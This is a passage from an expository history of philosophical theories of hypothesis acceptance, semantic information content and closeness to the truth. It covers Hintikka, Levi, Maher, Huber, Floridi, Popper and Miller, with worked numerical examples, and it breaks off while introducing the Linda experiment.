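Levi wrote "Information and Inference", which separated content from probability, after discussions in Helsinki with the Finnish philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Juhani Pietarinen. Hintikka and Pietarinen had published their own rule a year earlier, in "Semantic Information and Inductive Logic" (1966). They based both content and probability on a single logical probability. Like Hempel, they treated acceptance as a gamble in which the inquirer gains a hypothesis's content if it is true, but they disagreed with him about what the inquirer loses if it is false.

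If h is false, then not-h is true, and an inquirer who accepted h has missed the information in not-h. Hintikka and Pietarinen therefore set her loss at cont(not-h). Let p be the probability of h before the evidence (its prior probability) and c its probability given the evidence. Then cont(h) is 1 − p and cont(not-h) is p, so the expected utility of accepting h is

c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − cp − p + cp = c − p.

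The score is the amount by which the evidence has raised the probability of h. If h was already probable, its probability can rise only a little, so it cannot score highly.

This is much too lenient as a rule for judging one hypothesis at a time. A hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a positive score, although it is 98 percent likely to be false. Incompatible hypotheses can also both have positive scores. If polls raise Dunn's and Ortiz's chances of winning from 1/3 to 0.45 each, "Dunn wins" and "Ortiz wins" both score 0.117. An inquirer therefore has to compare all her options, and here she accepts "Dunn or Ortiz wins", which scores 0.233. Even then, hypotheses that the evidence has made equivalent can get different scores, a problem that Levi's M avoids.

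### Two hypotheses about an outbreak

Suppose that a health inspector is looking for the source of an illness in a village. Before the laboratory results arrive, she gives "contaminated water caused it" a probability of 0.60 and "water from the Mill Lane well caused it" a probability of 0.01. The results raise these to 0.80 and 0.30. With content measured as 1 minus the prior probability, and Levi's M set equal to the prior, the formulas give these scores:

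| Formula | Utility if h is true | Utility if h is false | Mill Lane well | Contaminated water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka and Pietarinen | cont(h) | −cont(not-h) | **0.29** | 0.20 |
| Hempel | cont(h) | −cont(h) | −0.396 | **0.24** |
| Levi, a = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 cont(h) | 0.5 cont(h) | **0.645** | 0.60 |
| Levi, a = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 cont(h) | 0.2 cont(h) | 0.438 | **0.72** |

The Mill Lane well hypothesis scores badly under Hempel's formula because, if it is false, the formula subtracts its whole content, 0.99. Hintikka and Pietarinen's formula subtracts only 0.01 for the same mistake, because the missed truth, "it was not the Mill Lane well", is very uninformative. Under their formula, a bold hypothesis therefore offers a large gain at the risk of only a small loss.

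With a = 0.5, Levi's utilities rank any set of hypotheses the same way as Hintikka and Pietarinen's, because each of his utilities is half of theirs plus one half, whether h is true or false. The expected values are therefore (0.29 + 1)/2 = 0.645 and (0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.60. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* (2014) gives Levi's score with the prior probability in place of M, which is c − qp in the notation used here. At q = 1 this becomes c − p, the same as Hintikka and Pietarinen's expected value.

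The order of the two hypotheses reverses when a is only about 0.54, so a slight extra concern about error is enough to favour the vaguer answer. If the inspector is also free to suspend judgment, her best choice is the well when a is below 0.54, contaminated water when a is between 0.54 and 2/3, and suspension when a is higher. At a = 0.8, for example, suspension scores 0.80, more than either hypothesis. *Good Science*, a dissertation on ethical, prudential and aesthetic factors in accepting hypotheses, makes the general point that emphasising truth can yield one "epistemic winner" and emphasising informativeness another. Valuing both truth and informativeness does not settle how much weight each should get, so the inspector needs some further reason for her choice of a, and Rudner's moral considerations could inform that choice.

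### Laws, lotteries and reasonable beliefs

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures gave every universal law a probability of 0 in an infinite population. Its score under Hintikka and Pietarinen's formula would be 0 − 0, whatever anyone observed. Hintikka had removed this obstacle by dividing the initial probability among statements about which kinds of individual exist. For swans that are either white or not, the complete answers are "all are white", "none are" and "there are some of each". Give each a prior of 1/3, and suppose that if there are some of each, every new swan has an independent probability of 1/2 of being white. After n white swans and no others, "all swans are white" has a probability of

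1 / (1 + (1/2)ⁿ).

Seeing two white swans raises the probability of "all swans are white" to 0.8 and lowers that of "there are both white and non-white swans" to 0.2. Hintikka and Pietarinen's score is then highest for "all swans are white", so an inquirer who follows it accepts a law about infinitely many swans after seeing two.

The Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen studied a more cautious approach in *Rules of Acceptance and Inductive Logic* (1968), building on work with Hintikka. This approach returns to a high threshold of probability, but applies it to laws first. The inquirer waits until one complete answer about which kinds exist has passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, she needs to observe seven white swans. She then accepts every general statement above the threshold. All of these follow from the complete answer that passed, because any statement incompatible with it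 has a probability of at most 0.01. The accepted laws are therefore consistent with each other, and she can accept whatever follows from them.

Under this approach, a person may accept a statement about an individual only if she can also accept the corresponding law. She may accept that the next swan is white because she accepts that all swans are, but she may not accept that ticket 17 will lose, because she would first have to accept that every ticket will lose. This blocks the lottery paradox but considerably restricts what she can accept. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug cures 99 percent of patients can never accept that the next patient will recover, because not all patients do.

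Rabinowicz (1979), in *Reasonable beliefs*, set out to extend Levi's theory instead. He identified two limitations in the theory. It depends on a question, as Levi granted, and it does not distinguish what is reasonable to believe from what is unreasonable not to believe. If the voter with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a boldness of exactly 0.9, "Dunn wins" and "Dunn or Ortiz wins" tie for the best score, at 0.3. It is reasonable for her to believe that Dunn wins, but she could accept only the weaker answer without any loss. Both answers entail that Reed loses, so it would be unreasonable for her not to believe that. Levi's instruction to take the weakest of the tied answers hides this distinction because it makes her suspend judgment about Dunn.

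Rabinowicz aimed to remove the dependence on questions as well, which is hard to do without weakening the notion of acceptance. If a belief counted as reasonable whenever it answered at least one legitimate question well, "Dunn wins" and "Dunn loses" would both be reasonable, since two voters with the same credences reached them by asking different questions. Yet nobody could hold both beliefs together.

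Mark Kaplan, an American philosopher, explained acceptance in terms of a choice between the same two aims in "A Bayesian Theory of Rational Acceptance" (1981). Roughly, a person accepts a proposition if she would put it forward as true when her only aims were to give a comprehensive account and avoid error. Ellery Eells argued in 1983 that Kaplan's theory does not escape the lottery paradox. The paradox threatens any account of this kind, because a person who would rather assert that ticket 1 loses than say nothing has the same reason to assert that each of the other tickets loses.

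Whether she would rather assert it than stay silent depends on the penalty for error. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, "ticket 1 loses" has a content of 0.001 and a probability of 0.001 of being false. Under Hempel's formula, the expected gain is 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999, and the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001, so asserting it is better than silence. Hintikka and Pietarinen set the penalty at 0.999, because she would have missed the very informative truth that ticket 1 wins. Her expected loss is then 0.000999, the same as her expected gain, so the assertion scores 0. Every other proposition about the winner also scores 0, as under Levi's rule at q = 1, so their formula, like his, needs a rule for ties.

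### Maher's defence of accepting improbable theories

Patrick Maher defends a theory of acceptance in *Betting on Theories* (1993). He defines acceptance as the mental state that a person expresses when she sincerely and intentionally asserts something. He distinguishes it from belief because he thinks the everyday idea of belief mixes several things that do not always occur together. For example, a person may sincerely assert a theory without being confident that it is exactly right.

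Jeffrey had wanted scientists to report probabilities and accept nothing. Maher replies in *Betting on Theories* that the history of science consists largely of unqualified assertions, with arguments for them and against their rivals, and seldom records anyone's probabilities. A philosopher with no theory of acceptance therefore can't assess most of what scientists have said or infer their credences from their assertions. This is a strong reason to study acceptance, though it does not show that scientists were right to assert so much.

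Bas van Fraassen held that to accept a theory is only to believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. Maher (1990), in *Acceptance without Belief*, agrees that acceptance does not require a high probability that the theory is true, and adds that it does not require a high probability of empirical adequacy either. On Maher's account, a scientist should accept a theory when doing so has the highest expected utility, and this utility can depend on how close the theory is to the truth.

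Maher's conditions on this utility, as Mapping Ignorance sets them out, are quite weak. Accepting a theory must be better if it is true than if it is false, and the value of accepting a given true theory must not depend on which possibility is actual. Accepting a true theory must be better than accepting a weaker statement that follows from it, and at least one true theory must be better to accept than a tautology. A complete true description must have a constant value, higher than that of a contradiction. Scientists with different utilities may all satisfy these conditions.

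A simple estimate shows how such a utility can favour an improbable statement. Suppose a chemist knows only that a sample weighs between 2 and 3 grams, with all weights in that range equally probable. Let the utility of accepting an interval be 1 minus both its width and its distance from the true weight.

- "Between 2 and 3 grams": 1 − 1 − 0 = 0
- "Between 2.25 and 2.75 grams": 1 − 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375
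- "Exactly 2.5 grams": 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75

The last number subtracted in each line is the average distance from the truth. The chemist does best to accept "exactly 2.5 grams", which has a probability of zero. For Levi this would be absurd, because his inquirer becomes certain of what she accepts and reasons from it as a premise. Maher's chemist can name 2.5 grams as her answer without changing her credences. It is less clear whether that counts as a sincere assertion, since most people would say "about 2.5 grams".

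Hempel wanted to add simplicity and predictive power to his utility, while Maher argues in *Scientific values* (1993), a chapter of the same book, that science values informativeness and closeness to the truth "and nothing else". Closeness to the truth matters because formulas such as c − qp handle refuted theories badly. When evidence has reduced c to 0 for every theory under consideration, the score depends only on content. Mapping Ignorance points out that Newtonian mechanics would then score higher if someone added the stories of the Greek gods to it.

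### Huber on plausibility and informativeness

The philosopher Franz Huber traced the conflict between probability and content back to Hempel's early work on confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and evidence that supports it. In 1945 Hempel listed conditions that this relation might satisfy. One was that evidence confirms whatever it entails. Another was that evidence for a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis entails. A third was that evidence for a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. The third condition has some appeal, since measurements showing that copper expands when heated seem to support the claim that all metals do.

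Hempel proved that these conditions cannot all hold. Let E be any evidence and H any hypothesis, however unrelated. E entails "E or H", so E confirms "E or H". But H also entails "E or H", so by the condition about stronger hypotheses, E confirms H. A wet street, for example, would confirm that the moon is hollow. Hempel gave up the condition about stronger hypotheses.

Carnap thought Hempel had confused evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability with evidence that makes the hypothesis probable enough. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's logic of confirmation*, objects that neither idea satisfies the condition Hempel gave up, so Carnap's reading doesn't explain why that condition was attractive. On Huber's reading, Hempel wanted hypotheses to be both plausible and informative. The conditions he kept describe plausibility, which passes from a hypothesis to logically weaker ones, while the one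 he dropped describes informativeness, which passes to logically stronger ones. Huber holds that Hempel saw that no single relation could satisfy all these conditions and chose plausibility.

Huber keeps both aims by comparing each hypothesis with its negation. A hypothesis is acceptable if it is at least as plausible as its negation and more informative, or more plausible and at least as informative. He allows several measures of informativeness, including 1 minus the prior probability, which Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used in 1948, four years before Carnap and Bar-Hillel's report. With this measure, the rule requires evidence to raise a hypothesis's probability from one half or less to one half or more.

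Neither of the inspector's hypotheses passes. The probability of the well hypothesis has reached only 0.30, and that of contaminated water began at 0.60, so its negation was more informative from the start. Using this measure to exclude dull hypotheses has a serious drawback, because "contaminated water caused it" would remain unacceptable even if its probability rose to 0.999.

Informativeness can instead mean how informative a hypothesis is about the evidence, which Huber measures by the probability of not-H given not-E. He reasons that an inquirer who has E and wants to strengthen H should delete possibilities in which E is false, since she knows that they are not actual. He rejects Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative measure because it increases when she deletes possibilities that are still open. Huber's measure does not help the inspector. Results that raised the well's probability thirtyfold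 had a probability of at most 1/30 beforehand. If they had not occurred, contaminated water would still have had a probability of at least 0.59, so the hypothesis that the water is contaminated is less informative about the results than its negation.

Huber's rule does not specify how much probability to trade for content, but it can disagree with the formulas that do. A hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 is acceptable under his rule, although it scores only 0.10 on Hintikka and Pietarinen's formula, against 0.29 for the well. Every hypothesis acceptable under Huber's rule has a positive score on their formula, because the evidence must have raised its probability, but a hypothesis with a positive score may not be acceptable. Huber concedes that few scientific theories reach a probability of one half. His fuller version uses ranking functions, which grade how firmly a person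 disbelieves something, and requires only that an acceptable hypothesis not be disbelieved. He also means less by "acceptable" than Levi does, since an acceptable hypothesis is a good candidate that nobody has to hold true.

### Disagreements about aims and about formulas

Hempel disagrees with Hintikka and Pietarinen about whether a detailed falsehood is worse than a vague one. This is a disagreement about an aim, although it looks technical. Two inspectors could agree on every probability and still differ on this, because one fears misleading her colleagues about many things and the other fears missing the source. The choice of a in Levi's rule and Maher's claim that simplicity has no scientific value of its own also concern aims.

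Other disagreements are about how to measure aims that the parties share. Levi's complaint about prior probabilities is one example, since anyone can check it by calculation. The lottery is another, for inquirers who agree that they want a consistent set of accepted statements. At a = 0.5, Hintikka and Pietarinen rank hypotheses the same way as Levi, once both sides use the same measure of content.

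Formulas can also be tested by how they rank hypotheses in the long run. Huber has proved that, given enough evidence to distinguish all the possibilities, a suitable formula will with probability 1 eventually rank every true hypothesis above every false one, and a more informative truth above any weaker truth that it entails. The difference c − p passes this test, but the logarithm of the ratio c/p, a popular rival measure of support, can fail it because it can keep ranking a weaker false hypothesis above a stronger one. The theorem sets no limit on how long the correct ranking will take to emerge, so an inquirer cannot use it to decide how bold to be now.

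Different aims matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose further tests give the inspector a probability of 0.95 for the Mill Lane well, 0.03 for other water and 0.02 for any other cause. "Mill Lane well" now scores 0.94 by Hintikka and Pietarinen's formula and 0.89 by Hempel's, while "contaminated water" scores 0.38 by both. "Mill Lane well" also passes Huber's test, because its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.95. With M still set to the original priors, a follower of Levi would name the well unless their boldness was below about 0.05.

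## 1963–2025: The content of contradictions, logical truths and false theories

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures give three results that look wrong. A contradiction has the highest possible values, a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Every theorem of mathematics has a value of zero on both measures. And a wildly false statement can have as much content as a true one. Suppose a day turns out hot, rainy and windy. The forecasts "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" each rule out seven of the eight possible combinations, so both have a cont of 0.875 and an inf of 3 bits, as D'Alfonso (2011) calculates in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*.

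### Contradictions

Carnap and Bar-Hillel admitted that it might seem strange for a contradiction to carry the most information, but replied that they did not mean information to imply truth. In their sense, a false sentence with a great deal of content is highly informative, and a contradiction has so much content that it is "too informative to be true".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel require a sentence to carry at least as much information as any sentence it entails. A contradiction entails every sentence, so it must carry the most information. Anyone who wants contradictions to carry less has to give up this requirement, at least for contradictions.

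Several authors made an exception of this kind. According to Luciano Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), some gave all contradictions a value of zero, and Jeffrey removed impossible outcomes before calculating anything. Floridi, an Italian philosopher then at Oxford, thought the problem was more fundamental and made truth a condition on information. On his view, "false information" is like "false policeman", which describes someone who is not a policeman, and unlike "false leg", which describes an artificial kind of leg. In *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* (2019), Lundgren argues for a concept of information that is neutral about truth.

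The disagreement is partly about the meaning of the word "information". If 200 guests come to an event, a forecast of 201 was false, but the caterer can still ask how useful it was, whether or not it counts as information. Floridi's theory also provides an answer to that question, since it assigns a degree of informativeness to false statements as well as true ones.

The degree depends on how far a statement departs from the actual situation. Floridi represents this discrepancy by a number d between −1 and 1. The complete truth has a d of 0, a tautology has 1 and a contradiction has −1. Other true statements fall between 0 and 1, and other false ones between −1 and 0. He calculates these intermediate values in two ways:

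- for a false statement, d = −(number of wrong details ÷ number of details)
- for a true statement, d = number of possibilities it leaves open ÷ number of all possibilities

The informativeness of the statement is then 1 − d².

Floridi's example has three individuals, a, b and c, and two predicates, so it has the same 64 possibilities as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census. Suppose that all three individuals are in fact young men.

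| Statement | True? | cont | d | 1 − d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three are young men | yes | 0.984 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b are young men | yes | 0.938 | 0.0625 | 0.996 |
| a is male | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a is male or female | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a is an old man, b and c are young men | no | 0.984 | −0.167 | 0.972 |
| a is an old woman, b is an old man, c is a young man | no | 0.984 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
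| all three are old women | no | 0.984 | −1 | 0 |
| a is male and a is female | no | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The contradiction now has the lowest value instead of the highest. A full description with one mistake is more informative than the true but vague "a is male", just as the caterer prefers "201 guests" to "between 100 and 200".

Because the formula squares d, the first departures from the truth lower informativeness less than later ones do. The first wrong detail out of six lowers it by 0.028, and the sixth lowers it by 0.306. Floridi wanted the reverse. He wrote that the first departures should lower informativeness more, as a first lie damages trust more than a fifth.

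D'Alfonso objects that the theory covers very few statements. The 64 possibilities yield 2⁶⁴ propositions, or about 18 billion billion, but Floridi's classes cover only 14 types. It is unclear, for example, how to count the wrong details in "a is female, or b is old and c is female". D'Alfonso also objects that the two ways of calculating d are not comparable. In the table, "a is male" and the description with three mistakes both score 0.75, although the first is true and the second would mislead anyone who relied on it.

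Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's theory fails even on contradictions. Floridi's own condition reserves the value −1 for them, but his formula also gives −1 to "all three are old women", which is possible, because all six of its details are wrong. Coghill adds that the formula never gives a contradiction −1. For example, "a is male and a is female" has one true part and one false part, so its d is −0.5 and its informativeness is 0.75.

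The objection about the old women is right. The objection about contradictions is weaker, because Floridi set their value directly and offered the formula only for statements that could have been true. But that means contradictions score zero because he stipulated it, much as earlier proposals made an exception of them.

Coghill's alternative puts truth and falsehood at right angles instead of at opposite ends of a line. Two atomic sentences, "it is rainy" and "it is windy", both true, give four possibilities and 16 propositions. A true proposition that leaves n possibilities open lies at a distance of r = (n − 1)/3 from the whole truth, and a false proposition lies at the same distance as its negation. The number of wrong details determines only the direction. Propositions with no wrong details lie along the vagueness axis, those with only wrong details lie along the misinformation axis,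 and mixtures lie between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the two components add up to r². Coghill defines informativeness as 1 − r², so informativeness, vagueness and misinformation always add up to 1.

"Rainy and windy" then scores 1, "rainy" scores 0.889, "rainy or windy" scores 0.556, and a tautology scores 0. A contradiction is the negation of a tautology, so it also scores 0, this time by calculation. But "not both rainy and windy" scores 1, the same as the whole truth it negates.

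Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, in front of two doors, one leading to a fortune and the other to death. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn the right door equally well from either, but only because she knows that the liar's statement is false. Someone who believes the statement "not both rainy and windy" learns nothing true about the weather and rules out the only correct answer. The measure also does not reflect how wrong a statement is. "Rainy but not windy" and "neither rainy nor windy" both score 0.556, and the second statement's extra mistake only moves some of the remainder from vagueness to misinformation.

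Rules that weigh content against probability hardly need these repairs. A contradiction has probability zero, and neither Hempel's comparative rule nor Levi's rule ever selects one.

If the voter replaced 1 − M(A) with inf(A) in Levi's weighted average of probability and content, a contradiction would have infinite expected utility for any a below 1, because its inf is infinite. She should then accept it however much she feared error. This is a reason to use a measure with an upper limit, such as cont, but not to make truth part of the definition of content. The voter also could not apply Floridi's measure directly, because it depends on who will actually win.

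This supports a suggestion in the blog post *What Does CONT() Measure?* that cont measures a statement's content, not the information it provides. Floridi wanted to keep cont too, though he called what it measures a quantity of data. An inquirer who keeps content and probability separate can use probability to deal with statements that cannot be true.

### Theorems

Mathematics raises the reverse problem, because a theorem rules out nothing and a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. Philosophers call this the scandal of deduction, since people plainly do learn from proofs. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, whose measures describe an ideal receiver, replied that a theorem can carry a lot of information in a psychological sense, which varies from person to person.

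Hintikka tried to find an objective measure that would still allow deduction to inform a reasoner with limited powers. He proposed that such a reasoner takes some descriptions of the world to be possible although they contain hidden contradictions. Suppose a description of a village says that it contains someone who likes everybody, including herself, and someone whom nobody likes. A village could contain either person, but not both. A reasoner who has not noticed this will count the description as possible. When she works out the conflict, she can rule the description out without making any observation.

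Surface information is Hintikka's name for the quantity that changes in this way. It gives weight to every description that has not yet failed a mechanical test for inconsistency. Depth information gives weight only to consistent descriptions, so an ideal receiver would calculate this quantity, and no deduction can increase it.

Suppose that a reasoner has eight equally weighted descriptions, two of which are inconsistent, though she does not know this yet. A theorem is true in the six consistent descriptions and false in the other two. At first the theorem rules out two of the eight descriptions, so its cont is 0.25 and its inf is 0.415 bits. Once she discovers the inconsistencies and deletes those two descriptions, the theorem rules out nothing and both measures fall to zero. A hypothesis that left open four of the eight, including the two inconsistent ones, now leaves open two of six.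 Reasoning alone has raised its cont from 0.5 to 0.667 and its inf from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

Calculating these quantities takes an enormous amount of work. Consider a language whose only predicate is "likes", a relation between two people. At depth 1, a description classifies people only by whether they like themselves. This gives two kinds of people, and so 2² = 4 possible lists of the kinds that exist. At depth 2, a description also classifies people by their relationships to others. A second person can be related to the first in eight ways, because each may or may not like the other and the second may or may not like herself. A person's kind now depends on whether she likes herself and on which of those eight relationships she has with others, which makes 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds. There are then 2⁵¹² possible lists of kinds, a number with 155 digits.

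At any fixed depth, a machine could in principle work through the whole list and calculate the surface information. Depth information is harder to calculate, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence in a language with relations, whether the sentence is consistent. A reasoner can approach the depth information of a sentence by going to ever greater depths, but she has no general method for telling how close she has come.

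The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on semantic information calls Hintikka's attempt heroic but "ultimately unsuccessful". One difficulty is that surface information increases only when a reasoner has to consider more individuals in relation to one another, which many hard deductions do not require. For example, if a contract's clauses concern 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of answers. Working out whether the clauses are compatible may be beyond any lawyer, but the deduction uses only "and", "or" and "not", so Hintikka's measure assigns it no information.

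A mathematician does not need Hintikka's measure to apply a rule of acceptance to an unproved conjecture. She can treat "the conjecture is true" and "the conjecture is false" as two open answers, each with an M of 1/2, although one of them is impossible. If her credence in the conjecture is 0.9 and her boldness is q = 0.5, then under Levi's rule she rejects "false", because her credence in it, 0.1, is below q × M = 0.25. Her M depends on which question she is asking, as it does in the mayoral race, so she does not need to know which descriptions are inconsistent. Few mathematicians would accept a conjecture this way, because they demand proof, which amounts to a very low boldness.

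### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Neither cont nor inf distinguishes false statements that are close to the truth from those that are far from it, and combining content with truth value does not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), any such combination makes two equally strong false statements equally good. The solar system has eight planets, so "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false. They have roughly the same content, but the first is much closer to the truth.

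Popper believed that science aims at the truth and makes progress, even though its theories are probably all false. These beliefs fit together only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. To express this difference, Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) divided a theory's consequences into its truth content, the set of true consequences, and its falsity content, the set of false ones. For example, "there are nine planets" has the true consequence "there are more than five planets" and the false consequence "the number of planets is odd".

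On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B when both of these conditions hold:

- A has every true consequence that B has
- A has no false consequence that B lacks

and either A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

The definition works well for true theories. They have no false consequences, so when one true theory entails another, the stronger of the two is closer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition can never rank one false theory as closer to the truth than another.

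Suppose A is false and closer to the truth than B. Since A is false, it has a false consequence f. There are two cases.

1. A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Then A entails "t and f", which is false because f is false. B does not entail "t and f", since it would then entail t. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition forbids.

2. B has a false consequence g that A lacks. Then B entails "if f then g", which is true because f is false. A does not entail "if f then g", since A entails f and would then entail g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

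Both cases are impossible, so A cannot be closer to the truth than B.

If a false theory entails a truth that another theory does not, it also entails a falsehood that the other does not. For example, "there are nine planets" entails the truth "there are fewer than a hundred planets", and "there are nine billion planets" does not. But "there are nine planets" also entails the falsehood "the number of planets is odd and less than a hundred", which "there are nine billion planets" does not entail.

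The proof does not require B to be false, so it also shows that a false theory cannot be closer to the truth than a tautology. Newton's mechanics, for example, would be no closer to the truth than "it will rain tomorrow or it will not".

Popper was tempted to compare theories by truth content alone. On that measure, a false theory gets closer to the truth whenever someone adds anything to it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer than "there are nine planets", because it entails everything the shorter statement does and more. Critics called this child's play. Other philosophers kept Popper's approach but counted only relevant consequences, which excludes artificial ones such as "if f then g". They then have to define relevance, and the most obvious definitions lose part of what a theory says. For instance, if only simple statements such as "it is hot" and their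 negations count, "hot or rainy" has no relevant consequences.

### Measuring the distance

Tichý and Hilpinen each proposed starting from how similar possibilities are to each other. If the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, there are eight possibilities, and a simple measure of the distance between two of them is the number of features in which they differ. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is at a distance of 1 from the truth and "cold, dry and still" is at a distance of 3.

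Most statements leave several possibilities open, so one also needs a rule for combining their distances. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging two numbers. One is the distance of the nearest open possibility, which is low when the statement is nearly true. The other is the sum of the distances of all the open possibilities, which is low when the statement is informative and accurate.

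The statement "hot", for example, leaves open four possibilities, at distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth. The lowest distance is 0 and the sum is 4, so the statement's distance from the truth is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

| Statement | True? | cont | Niiniluoto's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | yes | 0.875 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | yes | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| hot, rainy and still | no | 0.875 | 1 |
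| hot | yes | 0.5 | 2 |
| hot and dry | no | 0.75 | 2 |
| cold, dry and still | no | 0.875 | 3 |
| cold and dry | no | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| cold | no | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| hot or cold | yes | 0 | 6 |

Unlike Popper's definition, this measure can rank false statements against each other, and it puts "hot, rainy and still" closer to the truth than the true but vaguer "hot". Among true statements, a stronger one is always at least as close to the truth as a weaker one that it entails.

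However, some of its results are hard to accept. "Cold, dry and still" comes out closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although it only adds another mistake. This is because adding "still" rules out one of the two remaining possibilities, which lowers the sum by more than it raises the minimum. Averaging the distances of the remaining possibilities would correct this, giving 2.5 for "cold and dry" and 3 for "cold, dry and still". But the average places the true statement "hot or dry" (1.5) farther from the truth than the weaker true statement "hot or dry or windy" (1.43).

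This may not count against the average. The statements "the number of planets is eight, or between ten and twenty" and "the number of planets is eight, nineteen or twenty" are both true. The second is stronger, but the only wrong answers it allows are very bad ones. The average puts the first closer to the truth, at 6.4 against 7.7, while Niiniluoto's measure puts the second closer, at 11.5 against 38.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that cases like this may be enough to overturn Popper's principle that the stronger of two truths is always closer to the truth.

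Someone who accepts statements because they are close to the truth must also be careful about what she infers from them. Floridi noted that a person who prefers a slightly inaccurate statement need not prefer all its consequences. A caterer may plan for "201 guests" because it is close enough, but she should not infer that the number is odd and that one guest will have to sit alone at a table for two. Hempel required people to accept whatever follows from what they accept, and Levi's inquirer does so too. A rule that rewards closeness to the truth therefore fits Maher's idea of acceptance, which does not change a scientist's credences, better than it fits Levi's.

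### Miller's translation

Miller raised a deeper objection to measures of this kind. He introduced two new words for the weather. A day is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, so that it is hot if and only if it is rainy. A day is "arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. People could describe every kind of weather with "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" as completely as with "hot", "rainy" and "windy". A hot, rainy and windy day is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The false forecasts translate as follows:

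| Forecast | In the new words | Mistakes in the old words | Mistakes in the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy and windy | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| cold, dry and windy | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry and still | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The translation reverses the ranking. We cannot dismiss the new words as more complicated, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and would find the original words just as artificial.

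Floridi's theory has the same problem, since it also counts wrong details. The informativeness of "cold, rainy and windy" is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889 in the old words and zero in the new ones. With equal weights, cont does not change, because each forecast still rules out seven of the eight possibilities.

The difference affects what an inquirer should accept. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in "hot, rainy and windy", 0.3 in "cold, rainy and windy" and 0.3 in "cold, dry and still". She must name one complete description and wants the fewest expected mistakes. In the old vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" is best, with 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1 expected mistake. In the new vocabulary, the same description has 1.8 expected mistakes and "cold, dry and still" is best, with 1, although her evidence hasn't changed. Under Levi's rule, with an M of 1/8 for each of the eight possibilities and q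 = 1, she would accept in either vocabulary that the weather will be one of the three she considers likely.

One reply to Miller is that some words refer to real features of the world and others do not. On this view, heat, rain and wind are genuine properties, "minnesotan" is an arbitrary combination, and only mistakes about genuine properties should count. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science tells us which properties are genuine. But a scientist who is unsure which properties are genuine cannot always tell which of two theories is closer to the truth, even when she has relevant evidence. If she learns only that the day is rainy, she can conclude in the old words that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer than "cold, dry and windy", because the two differ only about rain, but she cannot conclude this in the new words. If she had evidence about which properties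 are genuine, perhaps from their causes and effects, she could still estimate the distances by weighting each vocabulary by its probability.

Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies do not express the same possibilities. He held that part of what makes something a possibility is which others it lies next to. "Hot, rainy and windy" lies next to "cold, rainy and windy", but their supposed translations differ in all three features, so at least one translation must be wrong. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or mass and momentum, and they usually regard the results as the same theory. If Tichý is right, these may be different theories whose distances from the truth nobody can compare.

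A more modest answer is enough for many practical purposes. A farmer deciding whether to harvest cares about rain and wind, not whether the day is minnesotan, so she has a reason to count mistakes in the original vocabulary. Closeness to the truth then depends on what she wants to know, as acceptance does for Levi. This would not have satisfied Popper, who wanted to say that Newton came closer to the truth than Kepler regardless of what anyone wanted to know.

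## 1983–2026: Experiments on accuracy and informativeness, and theories of guessing

Hempel and Levi asked how people should weigh probability against content. Psychologists have asked whether people do weigh the two when they answer questions they are unsure about, and philosophers have used the findings to build theories of guessing. Much of the debate concerns an experiment in which most people judged a detailed statement more probable than a vaguer one that follows from it.

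### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a short description of an invented woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

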